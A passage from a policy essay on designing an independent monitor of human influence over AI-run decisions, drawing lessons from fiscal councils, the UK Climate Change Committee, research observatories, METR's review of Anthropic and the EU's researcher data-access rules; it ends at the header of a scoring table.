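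Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. That November, according to MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010), Hungary's Fiscal Council complained that the new government's draft budget did not show in enough detail how the government had arrived at its main figures. The council also considered the government's medium-term projections grossly optimistic. A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting almost all the council's funding. By the end of the year parliament had abolished the council's staff, replaced its members and reduced its job to giving a broad opinion on the budget bill. The government said this was to save money.

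This account comes mainly from Kopits, who chaired the council and lost his post, but the changes to the law are on public record. The new council has an unpaid, part-time chair, and its other two members are the governor of the central bank and the head of the audit office. Its formal power grew, because Hungary's 2012 constitution requires its consent before parliament can adopt a budget. But it no longer had its own analysts, and the Fiscal Council (2012) relied on analyses by the audit office and the central bank to assess that year's budget bill.

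The government also tried to remove the governor of the central bank but failed, because the European Central Bank objected that this would break an EU treaty. No treaty protected the council. A national law can't fully protect a monitor from a government with enough votes to rewrite the law, so international minimum standards would protect an AI monitor better than another clause about terms of office.

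### Seven months without a chair

The OBR had a less dangerous crisis in November 2025, when a fault in how it published documents online let outsiders read its budget forecast before the chancellor gave her speech. An investigation found this was the "worst failure" in the office's history, according to PoliticsHome's *Richard Hughes Resigns As OBR Chair Over Budget Leak*, and Hughes, the chair, resigned on 1 December.

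An MP complained at a Treasury Committee hearing that the Treasury did not begin recruiting Hughes's successor until 20 February. The committee approved Jonathan Haskel, a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, only on 16 July. The two remaining members ran the OBR in the meantime. Tetlow's *A strong OBR is in everyone's interests* had warned that a chair who seemed more compliant than Hughes would undermine the office's independence. The MPs' veto protects against a bad nomination, but it doesn't help when a ministry takes more than six months to nominate anyone.

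The Treasury now publishes the OBR's market-sensitive documents on the government's website. This is more secure, but it leaves the ministry in charge of releasing its critic's reports.

Some critics object to the OBR's whole role. Davies's *headroom on the headroom* (2026) argues that British fiscal policy has worsened since 2010 because the rules depend on a five-year forecast that moves at random. Suppose a chancellor is on course to meet her rule with £10 billion to spare, and the next forecast is £12 billion worse. She has to find £2 billion quickly, and the easiest way is to postpone a railway. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, blames governments for leaving such thin margins. In September, the committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) rejected fundamental reform.

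Hillier is right that a larger margin would prevent much of the trouble, and a pandemic and an energy crisis have also damaged public finances since 2010. But Davies identifies a danger for an AI monitor. Its early figures would be far noisier than the OBR's, so no law should require a ministry to hire or dismiss staff because one figure changed.

### Draft clauses for an AI monitor

A law that applied these lessons to human influence could contain the following clauses:

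1. **Duty.** The monitor shall report every year on human influence over decisions about benefits, hiring, lending and medical care.
2. **Members.** Each member serves one nine-year term. A parliamentary committee must consent to every appointment and dismissal, and makes the appointment itself if ministers nominate nobody within three months.
3. **Money.** Parliament sets the budget for five years at a time, separately from any ministry's.
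4. **Information.** Departments, and companies that make these decisions or supply software for them, must provide records and explanations within two weeks.
5. **Methods.** The monitor alone chooses its methods, publishes its own reports and states its main assumptions in each one.
6. **Advance estimates.** No department may hand such decisions to AI until the monitor has published an estimate of the effects.
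7. **Advice.** The monitor may compare alternatives but may not recommend one.
8. **Response.** The government must act on each finding or publish its reasons for not doing so within two months.

Clause 4 goes well beyond the law on either budget office, and companies would fight it. Clause 6 follows the CBO's practice of estimating costs before a vote. Suppose a benefits agency has 500 caseworkers who each decide 80 claims a month, or 40,000 in all. The minister plans to buy software and keep 60 caseworkers. The monitor would report that, without the software, the remaining staff could decide 4,800 claims a month, or 12% of the total. It could add that keeping 200 caseworkers would raise this to 40%, and give the cost of the extra 140 salaries. Parliament would then decide whether the extra security was worth the money.

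### What an AI monitor would lack

A fiscal council and a finance ministry can disagree about the size of next year's deficit, but international accounting standards define what a deficit is. An AI monitor would have to persuade people that it was measuring the right thing before it could argue about its size.

Fiscal councils also find out whether their forecasts were right. If the OBR forecasts a deficit of 3% of GDP and the result is 5%, anyone can see the error. The law requires it to publish a report every year explaining such differences, according to a Treasury minister's statement to Parliament recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). An AI monitor would lack this check if it reported that people had lost influence over lending, because no later statistic could confirm or refute the claim. A minister could dismiss every such report as alarmist,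 and the monitor would never have to admit it if it had exaggerated.

The monitor could reduce this problem by making narrow predictions that can be tested. A one-day shutdown, like the one suggested for the bank's loan software, would show whether the benefits agency's staff could decide 12% of claims unaided. A few years of accurate estimates would give people a reason to trust the monitor's broader judgements. But the test would measure only what the staff can do, and the agency could pass it while ignoring the people who claim benefits.

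An AI monitor would also start without a rule to apply. The OBR does not have to decide how much debt is too much, because the government sets the limit and the OBR compares it with the forecast. No government has set a limit on how many of its decisions software may make. If Parliament set a rule, such as a minimum reserve of trained staff, the monitor could report any breach without having to decide how much reliance on software is too much.

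Fiscal councils get help from lenders that an AI monitor could not expect. In 2022, lenders raised the British government's borrowing costs within days because it had ignored the Office for Budget Responsibility. Lenders do not charge a higher interest rate when a ministry replaces its caseworkers with AI.

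## Climate committees whose reports governments must answer

Britain's Climate Change Committee relies on the Climate Change Act 2008, which sets legal targets and requires the committee to report on them every year and ministers to reply by a fixed date. It can't count on support from lenders, because they don't charge a government more for missing an emissions target. The UK Government's *Government Response to the first annual Progress Report* describes this yearly cycle of reports and replies as a way to keep the country on track through "a process of change that will span many decades". A gradual loss of human influence over AI-run systems would also need monitoring for decades.

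### From a legal target to a reply

The committee is a small public body of experts, independent of government, though ministers appoint its members. The Act originally required Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019 Parliament raised the target to net zero, which means emitting no more than the country removes from the air.

A target for 2050 puts little pressure on a minister who will retire long before then, so the Act also requires carbon budgets. Each limits total emissions over five years, and Parliament sets it about twelve years in advance on the committee's advice. Ministers who propose a level other than the one the committee recommends must publish their reasons. For the Seventh Carbon Budget, which covers 2038 to 2042, ministers accepted the committee's figure of 535 million tonnes, about 87% below the 1990 level. Parliament then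 voted it into law, according to the Zemo Partnership's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026).

The committee reports to Parliament on progress each June. Section 37 of the Act gives the government until 15 October to respond to "the points raised". The following June, the committee assesses what the government has done about its earlier recommendations, much as auditors do.

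The deadline is soft because the minister who has to meet it can extend it by order, and the order stands unless Parliament votes it down. In 2019 the government replied on the day of the deadline, 15 October, as Hansard (2019) records. The replies to the four reports from 2022 to 2025 all came after that date. The reply to the 2022 report came five and a half months late, on 30 March 2023. For the 2023 report, ministers extended the deadline through *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023) and replied eleven days after the original date. They took about two extra months in 2024 and two extra weeks in 2025, but they answered every report.

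### What happened to the 2025 recommendations

The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2025), published on 25 June, made 43 priority recommendations to the UK government. The *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025), published on 29 October, answers them one by one. It doesn't label its answers "accepted" or "refused", so the labels below are interpretations. The last column comes from the Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026).

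| Recommendation | Reply, October 2025 | Progress by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Count international flights and shipping in carbon budgets | Accepted: will legislate at "a convenient opportunity" | Strong: regulations put to Parliament |
| Buy enough renewable power in the next auction | Accepted: has reformed the auction | Good |
| Connect no new homes to the gas grid from 2026 | Accepted in part: new building standard, dates to follow | Moderate |
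| Take levies off electricity bills | Deferred: plans "in due course" | Some but insufficient |
| Rule out hydrogen for heating homes | Deferred: will consult | None |
| Allow only low-carbon heating systems to be installed after 2035 | Refused: does not want to restrict consumers | None |
| Fund a long-term programme for public buildings | Refused: no new capital funding in this spending period | None |

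Of the 43 recommendations, the committee found good progress on eight, moderate progress on 13, some but insufficient progress on 17 and no progress on four. It was too early to judge the remaining one. Three of the four with no progress are in the table. The government had deferred or refused all three, so their lack of progress was predictable from its October reply.

The 17 with insufficient progress are harder for Parliament to handle, because a reply can describe a lot of activity without committing the government to enough of it. On electricity prices, for example, the government agreed with the committee's diagnosis and promised to work "relentlessly". It later removed some levies, but electricity still became more expensive relative to gas over the year.

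Governments can also make their overall record look better than it is. In 2024 the UK Government's *Accelerating to net zero* counted ministers as "already acting or partially acting" on all 35 of that year's recommendations. The year before, a different government claimed to be partly or fully acting on 85% of the priority recommendations. edie's *Government rubbishes CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels* notes that this claim rested mainly on existing commitments. The committee had just found credible plans for only a quarter of the emission cuts required.

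That share is more informative than a count of recommendations, because it weights each policy by the tonnes it should save. In 2026 the committee calculated it for Britain's pledge under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, to cut emissions by 68% between 1990 and 2030. Meeting the pledge requires annual emissions 157 million tonnes below a baseline without the policies being assessed. The committee sorted the 157 million tonnes by the quality of the plans behind them:

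| Quality of the plan | Share of the required cut |
|---|---|
| Credible: funding and timetable in place, or delivery already going well | 44% |
| Some risks | 15% |
| Significant risks | 19% |
| Insufficient | 4% |
| No plan | 17% |

The 17% with no plan also shows how much difference a legal target makes. The 2030 pledge is an international commitment that the Act does not require ministers to meet. Even if everything in the government's plan works, it would cut emissions by only 65%, which falls short of the pledge. The same plan meets all three of the carbon budgets it covers, which are law.

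Some of that compliance exists only on paper. The plan relies heavily on engineered removals, which take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it, to meet the budget for 2033 to 2037. The committee found significant risks or insufficient plans behind 94% of those removals. A legal target can make a ministry produce a plan that adds up, but someone independent still has to check whether the plan is credible.

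### Evidence of influence

Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, researchers at the London School of Economics, studied how politicians used the committee's work during its first decade by analysing references to it in parliamentary debates and interviewing people involved in climate policy. Members of different parties cited the committee, mostly as a trusted source of information, and some used its findings to argue for stronger policies.

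This is good evidence that the committee changed what politicians argued about, but weaker evidence that it changed what governments did. An MP who already wants more wind farms will cite a report that supports them. People who work in climate policy may also overrate an institution that makes their work more important.

Britain's emissions record doesn't show how much effect its climate committee has had either, because a country can meet a target for reasons unrelated to its monitor. Emissions are now 50% below the 1990 level, and Britain met its first three carbon budgets. Almost half of the reduction since 2008 came from electricity supply, where coal has disappeared, but carbon taxes and cheaper wind power also contributed to that. In 2025 industrial emissions fell largely because the blast furnaces at the Port Talbot steelworks had closed.

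The clearest effects came through the courts. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's Net Zero Strategy broke the Act, after Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project sued. The policies officials could quantify added up to about 95% of the cuts needed for the Sixth Carbon Budget, and the minister had approved the strategy without knowing how much each would contribute. The government wrote a new plan, and in May 2024 the same groups defeated that too. The minister had assumed that every policy would deliver in full, without enough information about the risks of each.

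The campaigners cited the committee's findings that few of the plans were credible. The judges examined what ministers knew when they approved the plans and whether they had followed the Act, without ruling that the committee was right and the government wrong. The committee's reports helped expose the plans' weaknesses, and the court had legal budgets to enforce.

Each replacement plan appeared on the same day as an overdue reply to the committee. The UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 recommendations* (2023) came out with the first on 30 March 2023, and Miliband (2025), then energy secretary, announced the second with the October 2025 reply. Ministers probably wanted to present everything at once. Judging by the timing, they also seem to have taken the court's deadline more seriously than the section 37 deadline, which they could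 move themselves.

### The charge that an unelected body steers policy

The committee has no power to make policy. Ministers propose the budgets, Parliament votes on them, and the government can reject every recommendation if it finds another way to cut emissions. In its 2026 report, the committee accepts this and welcomes different choices that cut emissions by a similar amount.

Critics have a better argument about how Parliament approves the targets. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, complained that the Commons had debated the latest carbon budget for only 17 minutes and had given little thought to the hard choices needed to meet it. A vote like that can bind governments for more than a decade, and campaigners can take them to court over it.

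The committee shares part of this concern. In 2025 it recommended that the government publish draft policies for the Seventh Carbon Budget before Parliament voted on the budget. The government replied that it would publish an assessment of costs and benefits before the vote and a delivery plan only afterwards. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), the government has since accepted other changes that MPs proposed, including three months for scrutiny, a debate on the floor of the Commons and a yearly oral statement. The oral statement will make it harder for ministers to rely on vague written replies.

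Other critics complain that the law is too weak. A government that exceeds a carbon budget must publish proposals for making up the excess later, but it is not fined, and no minister loses office. Ministers can also change the 2050 target by order, though UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008* (2008) requires them to take the committee's advice into account first and to win a vote in Parliament.

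The arrangement may not survive. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. Ward (2025) disputes her reasons in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, though he works at a climate research institute that favours such laws. On 2 September 2026 Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, brought a motion for repeal. Such motions rarely change the law, but they put a party's position on record. Reform UK, now a major party, also campaigns against net zero, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026).

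Almost every MP supported the Act in 2008. The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026) concludes that this consensus has broken down because of high gas prices and the cost of living. A monitor of human influence could lose cross-party support in the same way if voters came to associate it with higher bills or slower public services.

### Scotland's abandoned target

Scotland adopted a stricter law that set a target for every year, including a 75% cut in emissions by 2030. The same committee reported on Scotland's progress. By March 2024 Scotland had missed eight of its last twelve annual targets, and the committee concluded that the 2030 target was no longer credible. The Scottish government dropped it the next month. The decision angered the Greens, who shared power with the governing party, and the power-sharing agreement soon collapsed. The first minister, Humza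 Yousaf, resigned within two weeks of the government announcing its decision.

Few monitors have had such a visible effect. After that number, the government could not pretend it was on course. But this did not lead Scotland to meet the target. Its parliament instead replaced the annual targets with five-year carbon budgets, set in line with the committee's advice, as the Climate Change Committee's *CCC Mitigation Monitoring Framework* explains. The change was partly sensible, because one cold winter can raise a single year's emissions, but it also let the government avoid breaking the existing law, which it was about to do.

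The Scottish Government's replies became easier to read than the UK government's. It records that it accepted or partially accepted all 18 of the committee's latest recommendations, but a partial acceptance could leave out much of what the committee recommended.

New Zealand copied much of the British model in 2019. Its Climate Change Commission recommended a stricter target for methane, much of which comes from livestock, but in October 2025 the government announced that it would weaken the target from a cut of 24–47% by 2050 to a cut of 14–24%.

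### A number for human influence

The committee also reports every two years on adaptation, or how well Britain is preparing for floods, heat and other effects of climate change. The government must also answer these reports under section 37, and it published its latest answer on the same day as its reply on emissions. But the law sets no measurable target for adaptation, so this is close to an experiment on what a duty to respond achieves without a numerical target.

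The committee found in 2025 that the "vast majority" of adaptation plans had made virtually no progress in two years, according to techUK's *Government responds to the Climate Change Committee's 2025 report on climate adaptation* (2025). It asked for clear objectives and measurable targets, and the government promised to set objectives. The comparison with emissions cuts is imperfect, because cheaper wind turbines and electric cars have helped cut emissions, and no similar technology protects a whole country from flooding. But it still suggests that a duty to respond achieves little when nobody can tell whether the response is adequate.

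Human influence over AI-run systems has no common unit, so it is currently more like adaptation to climate change than emissions, which are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a minister rejects a rule on boilers and promises more electric cars instead, the committee can calculate whether the cars would save as much. There is no similar way to calculate how many reviewed loan decisions would make up for an unreviewed benefit refusal.

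Parliament could instead set separate targets for different services. The most practical target is the share of a service's usual decisions that its staff could make without AI, which a drill can test. Parliament could also set a minimum share of refusals that a person must reconsider on request within, say, ten days. This second target would protect the people affected by the decisions as well as the skills of the staff.

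The committee's way of grading plans would transfer easily to a target like this. Take the earlier benefits agency, whose 60 caseworkers could decide 4,800 of its 40,000 monthly claims without AI, or 80 each. Suppose the law required it to reach 20%, or 8,000 a month, by 2032. It would need capacity for another 3,200:

| Plan | Extra claims a month | Share of the gap | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 20 caseworkers, with money in the budget | 1,600 | 50% | Credible |
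| Hire 10 more, if the Treasury agrees | 800 | 25% | Significant risks |
| Nothing proposed | 800 | 25% | No plan |

A finding like this would show Parliament, years before the deadline, that there was no reliable plan for closing half the gap, so a minister could not answer it by listing new training courses.

The 20% target would be much harder to defend than a carbon budget. Scientists can estimate how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, and net zero is a natural end point because warming largely stops when net emissions do. There is no similar evidence for how large a reserve of trained staff should be. Parliament would have to treat the first targets as provisional and change them as evidence arrived, but this would also give a government about to miss a target an excuse to lower it.

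Measuring human influence would also take more work, because a monitor would have no official inventory to start from. The committee can rely on one for emissions, so it rarely has to demand records from companies.

### A draft duty to respond

A duty modelled on section 37 could close some of the gaps that British ministers have used:

| Draft clause | Weak point |
|---|---|
| 1. The minister responsible shall answer every recommendation in Parliament within 90 days of the monitor's annual report. | A vague recommendation will get a vague answer. |
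| 2. Each answer shall be "accepted", "accepted in part" or "refused". For anything accepted, it shall give an action, a budget and a date. | "In part" can mean almost nothing. |
| 3. A minister who refuses shall give reasons and name another measure that would do as much to meet the target. | Nobody can compare two measures without a common unit. |
| 4. Only a parliamentary committee may extend the deadline, once, by up to 30 days. | The governing party usually has a majority on the committee. |
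| 5. The monitor shall publish its assessment of the answers within 60 days, and the minister shall then take questions in Parliament. | Embarrassment is the only penalty. |
| 6. If a service misses its target, the minister shall publish a plan for meeting it within six months. | A court can reject a badly reasoned plan but can't make a good one work, and Parliament can lower the target. |

Ninety days is slightly less than section 37 allows after a late-June report, and half the six months described in *Section 47* of the explanatory notes to Northern Ireland's climate law. Ministers would object that a complicated recommendation needs longer, but they could use clause 2 to accept part of it and give a date for the rest, which would at least put the delay on record.

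Clause 1 is written for a monitor that may make recommendations. If the law only let it compare options, as the Congressional Budget Office does, ministers would have to answer its findings instead, and clause 3 would apply to any finding they chose not to act on.

The draft binds only ministers, but they can be made to answer for private activity too. In climate policy, the government answers for emissions from private cars and factories and can regulate both. It could answer for private lending in the same way. If a bank no longer had enough staff to decide its loans, the finance minister would have to explain what the bank's regulator would do about it. But the monitor would first have to know how many loans the staff could decide, and that information belongs to the bank.

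## Universities, non-profit groups and company data

Universities and non-profit groups can't make a bank hand over that information either. They work with public records, volunteers' answers and whatever companies choose to share. But no minister has to approve their questions, they can publish within weeks, and they can criticise a government without risking a job that the government controls.

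*Algorithms under scrutiny*, an essay from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, argues that an independent observatory could have exposed SyRI earlier. SyRI was a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that disproportionately targeted poor neighbourhoods for years before a court ruled against it. An observatory might well have spotted this pattern, provided it could find out where officials were using the system. However, the essay's examples of observatories include ones run by the OECD and the European Commission, which are less free to criticise governments than a university is.

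*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what AI developers publish about their own models with what outsiders publish about them. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties. It scores their detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

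Those averages probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers found third-party sources by searching for evaluations of each subject, so outsiders who had evaluated nothing were unlikely to enter the sample, whereas developers who ignored a subject scored zero. The scores also measure how fully a source describes an evaluation, not the evaluation's quality. The researchers' ten interviews with developers help explain the low scores. One interviewee said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay".

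Outsiders can't report on everything that developers leave out. Only 8% of developers' release reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders published almost nothing on the subject because developers hold the records. The study did not cover effects on society as a whole, such as the concentration of authority.

### A compendium, a list of incidents and a scorecard

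Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly collection of figures on AI research, test results, investment, jobs, laws and public opinion. Its staff take most of the data from other organisations. The 2026 edition cites a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The Census Bureau, which counts every American firm equally, put the figure that autumn at about 25%. A reader who sees only the Index's 91% could easily mistake it for the share of all firms that use AI.

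Stanford hosts the AI Index, and earlier editions listed Google and OpenAI among their supporters. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-chaired the index's steering committee for several years. These ties are a reason to check which figures the editors choose, although most of the figures come from public sources.

The AI Incident Database relies on people, unlike the OECD's incident monitor, which uses language models. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors decide whether it describes harm or near harm involving an AI system and whether it belongs with an existing incident. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the database on grants, donations and volunteers' time. The 2025 AI Index used the database's count of 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. This count might fall if the non-profit lost half its editors, even if AI were causing more harm.

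The Global Index on Responsible AI scores 135 countries out of 100 on how they govern AI. Researchers around the world gathered more than 68,000 data points in local languages, covering November 2023 to September 2025. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) report an average score of about 35 in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*. They looked for both policies and evidence that governments carry them out, and found such evidence in only 55% of cases where a framework was active.

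The index also reduces a country's score if there is credible evidence that its government uses AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk. An intergovernmental body would struggle to do this, because those governments would have to approve the report. But outside funding also creates pressure. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign Office paid for most of the work, and the Canadian government and the Inter-American Development Bank also contributed.

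A country can score well on the Global Index for its human oversight laws even if its officials approve every AI recommendation within seconds. The index is more useful for showing where a monitor could begin. Fewer than one in five governments require disclosure of their own algorithmic systems, and only 28 countries have an independent oversight body for AI. In most countries, a monitor would therefore have to find the government's AI systems before it could ask who makes the decisions.

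### What people delegate to Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer to measuring delegation because it examines what people actually ask an AI to do. Anthropic publishes it from samples of conversations with its model Claude. Software matches each conversation to a task in the US Labor Department's list of occupations. Claude then sorts the conversations into five patterns, illustrated here with requests that a loan officer might make:

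| Pattern | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | "Write a letter refusing this application." |
| Feedback loop | Automation | "Your formula still gives an error. Fix it." |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | "Make my second paragraph kinder." |
| Learning | Augmentation | "Explain how lenders treat irregular income." |
| Validation | Augmentation | "Check my estimate of what they can afford." |

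In the first report, published in February 2025, automation made up 43% of conversations and augmentation 57%. In August the figures were 49% and 47%, and in November they were 45% and 52%, with the rest unclassified. Automation was much more common among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, at 77% in August 2025.

Anthropic's data on how people use Claude are among the best public data on delegation because, like payment records, they don't depend on survey answers. But people can hand over a task without handing over the decision behind it. An officer who asks Claude for a refusal letter may have spent an hour considering the application. Another might ask Claude to explain the case against an applicant, which would count as learning, and then follow its answer without further thought. Anthropic can see the request but usually not what the officer does next. Its January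 2026 report partly addresses this problem by adding a rating of how much decision-making users delegate.

The totals also depend on who uses Claude. If 45% of personal chats and 77% of requests from business software are automation, and each group supplies half of the total, overall automation is 61%. If business software's share grows to nine-tenths, overall automation rises to 74%, even though the rate within each group is unchanged. The index therefore needs separate figures for each group. People who use other companies' models may also behave differently.

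The most serious limitation is that Anthropic owns the data it is reporting on. It chooses the sample, classifies the conversations with its own model, and decides which results to release and when. Outsiders can recalculate percentages from the summary data Anthropic publishes, but they can't read the conversations to check whether the model classified them correctly. Anthropic could also stop publishing if the figures became embarrassing. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT used different categories (asking, doing and expressing), so a monitor can't combine the two companies' results.

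### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An AI company's own research may become AI-run sooner than a hospital or a ministry does. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

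METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Different ways of analysing the test results gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. But METR thought AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This suggests that Anthropic still needed people for that work.

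Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

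Anthropic had a legitimate reason for its redactions, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could be dangerous as well as commercially valuable. But a reader can't tell whether a particular redaction protects a secret or spares the company embarrassment. HIIG writes that nobody can suppress or selectively disclose an observatory's findings. METR could publish its main conclusions, but not the evidence that would let others test them. Its agreement did allow it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

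Anthropic also controlled what METR examined. According to Bot Mutiny, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the review. An auditor with a legal right to the records could have continued with the check.

Even so, the public learned something through METR's access that it could not have learned otherwise. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR could read put the central estimate just below two but described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

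The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The timing doesn't prove that METR prompted the statement.

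*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to restrain it, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It took no payment for its assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

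These ties have not kept METR from criticising the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's researchers also disagree with one another in public. After Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the code was as good as before. He noted that some colleagues disagreed.

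Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access", but the promise is voluntary. METR recognises that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply through a national regulator for internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and be able to protect the data. They must also show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and publish their results free of charge.

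If the regulator approves the request, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for a change within 15 days, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must then propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. METR had no regulator to make such a decision when Anthropic redacted its evidence.

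Researchers have been able to apply for internal data only since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Article 40 also covers publicly visible platform data, such as posts, but platforms have resisted sharing even that. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The fine shows that regulators can enforce researchers' rights, but enforcement can take years, which is too long for a doctoral student to wait.

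Article 40 could help researchers monitor human influence over culture. A researcher might ask a video platform how much of its viewing time went to AI-made videos, and how much of that viewing came from the platform's own recommendations. This is close to one of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues proposed. But the research must concern systemic risks, which in this Act are risks from very large platforms and search engines, such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. A researcher can't use Article 40 to find out how a bank decides who gets a loan.

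### Paying for independent verification

Independent verification organizations would be licensed outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organizations earn official status as verifiers but does not require any AI company to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, but only for catastrophic risks.

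Kalkar and colleagues warn that a company free to choose and pay its verifier will tend to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

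Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would then choose a verifier for each job and pay it for completing agreed stages of work, whatever the result. Verifiers could not sell advice to companies they evaluate, and their staff could not work on the evaluation of a company in which they or their close relatives held shares. If a company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator could order it to. If evidence was still missing, the verifier could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding records.

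The full report would go to the company, the body that licenses verifiers, and any regulators or courts that needed it. The public would get a statement of the result and its limits, along with anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. This is stricter than the arrangement between METR and Anthropic, because the company could not suppress an important finding. But much of the evidence would still be confidential, and readers would have to trust the licensing body as well as the verifier.

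Each verification record would state how a system divides decisions between people and AI, which is the most useful detail for monitoring human influence. If verifiers examined 200 hiring systems and found that nobody checked rejections in 60 of them, they could publish that total without naming any employer. The total would mean little if only careful employers volunteered. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to require verification based on the risks of each use, including uses far less extreme than a biological weapon.

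The scheme needs several institutions that don't yet exist. Qualified evaluators are few, and they are often socially close to AI companies' staff. Some of the scheme's designers work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, and those organisations could benefit from compulsory fees. This possible conflict of interest is a reason for lawmakers to get a separate estimate of the cost, but it doesn't weaken the comparison with credit ratings.

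### When people doubt the official figures

A gradual loss of human influence could take twenty years to measure, but research grants often last about three years, so a university team would have to renew its grant six times. If each renewal had a 90% chance of success, the team would have a 53% chance of finishing. HIIG recommends funds with several donors, which would help unless all the donors lost interest at the same time.

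An outside monitor is most valuable when people have stopped trusting the official one. Cavallo could expose Argentina's false inflation figures because he collected prices himself, and Ramp's payment records offer a partial check on the Census Bureau's figures for AI use. Researchers could also check official figures on how often AI makes decisions without human review. Suppose a government reported that 5% of large employers let AI reject job applicants with nobody checking. If a university asked a sound random sample of 1,000 large employers the same question and got 20%, the standard error would be just over one percentage point, and the government would find it hard to attribute the gap to chance.

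A second opinion that depends on a company's data is less secure, because the company can stop sharing it. ADP, an American payroll company, had for years given the Federal Reserve detailed figures on employment at its clients. It stopped in August 2025, the same month President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Five weeks later the government shut down, and the official jobs figures stopped too.

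## One dedicated observatory or monitoring spread across agencies

None of the bodies described so far could, on its own, monitor human influence over AI-run systems. A government could create a new observatory or divide the work among agencies that already have some of the necessary powers. Dividing the work would succeed only if one agency's strengths made up for another's gaps.

### Where the gaps coincide

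The table shows how the main candidates and models score on the four tests. A 2 means the body passes, a 1 that it passes in part, and a 0 that it fails. The mandate column shows whether the body's task covers human influence over AI-run systems. The scores in the other columns are based on the body's current work.

| Body | Mandate | Independence | Data powers | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
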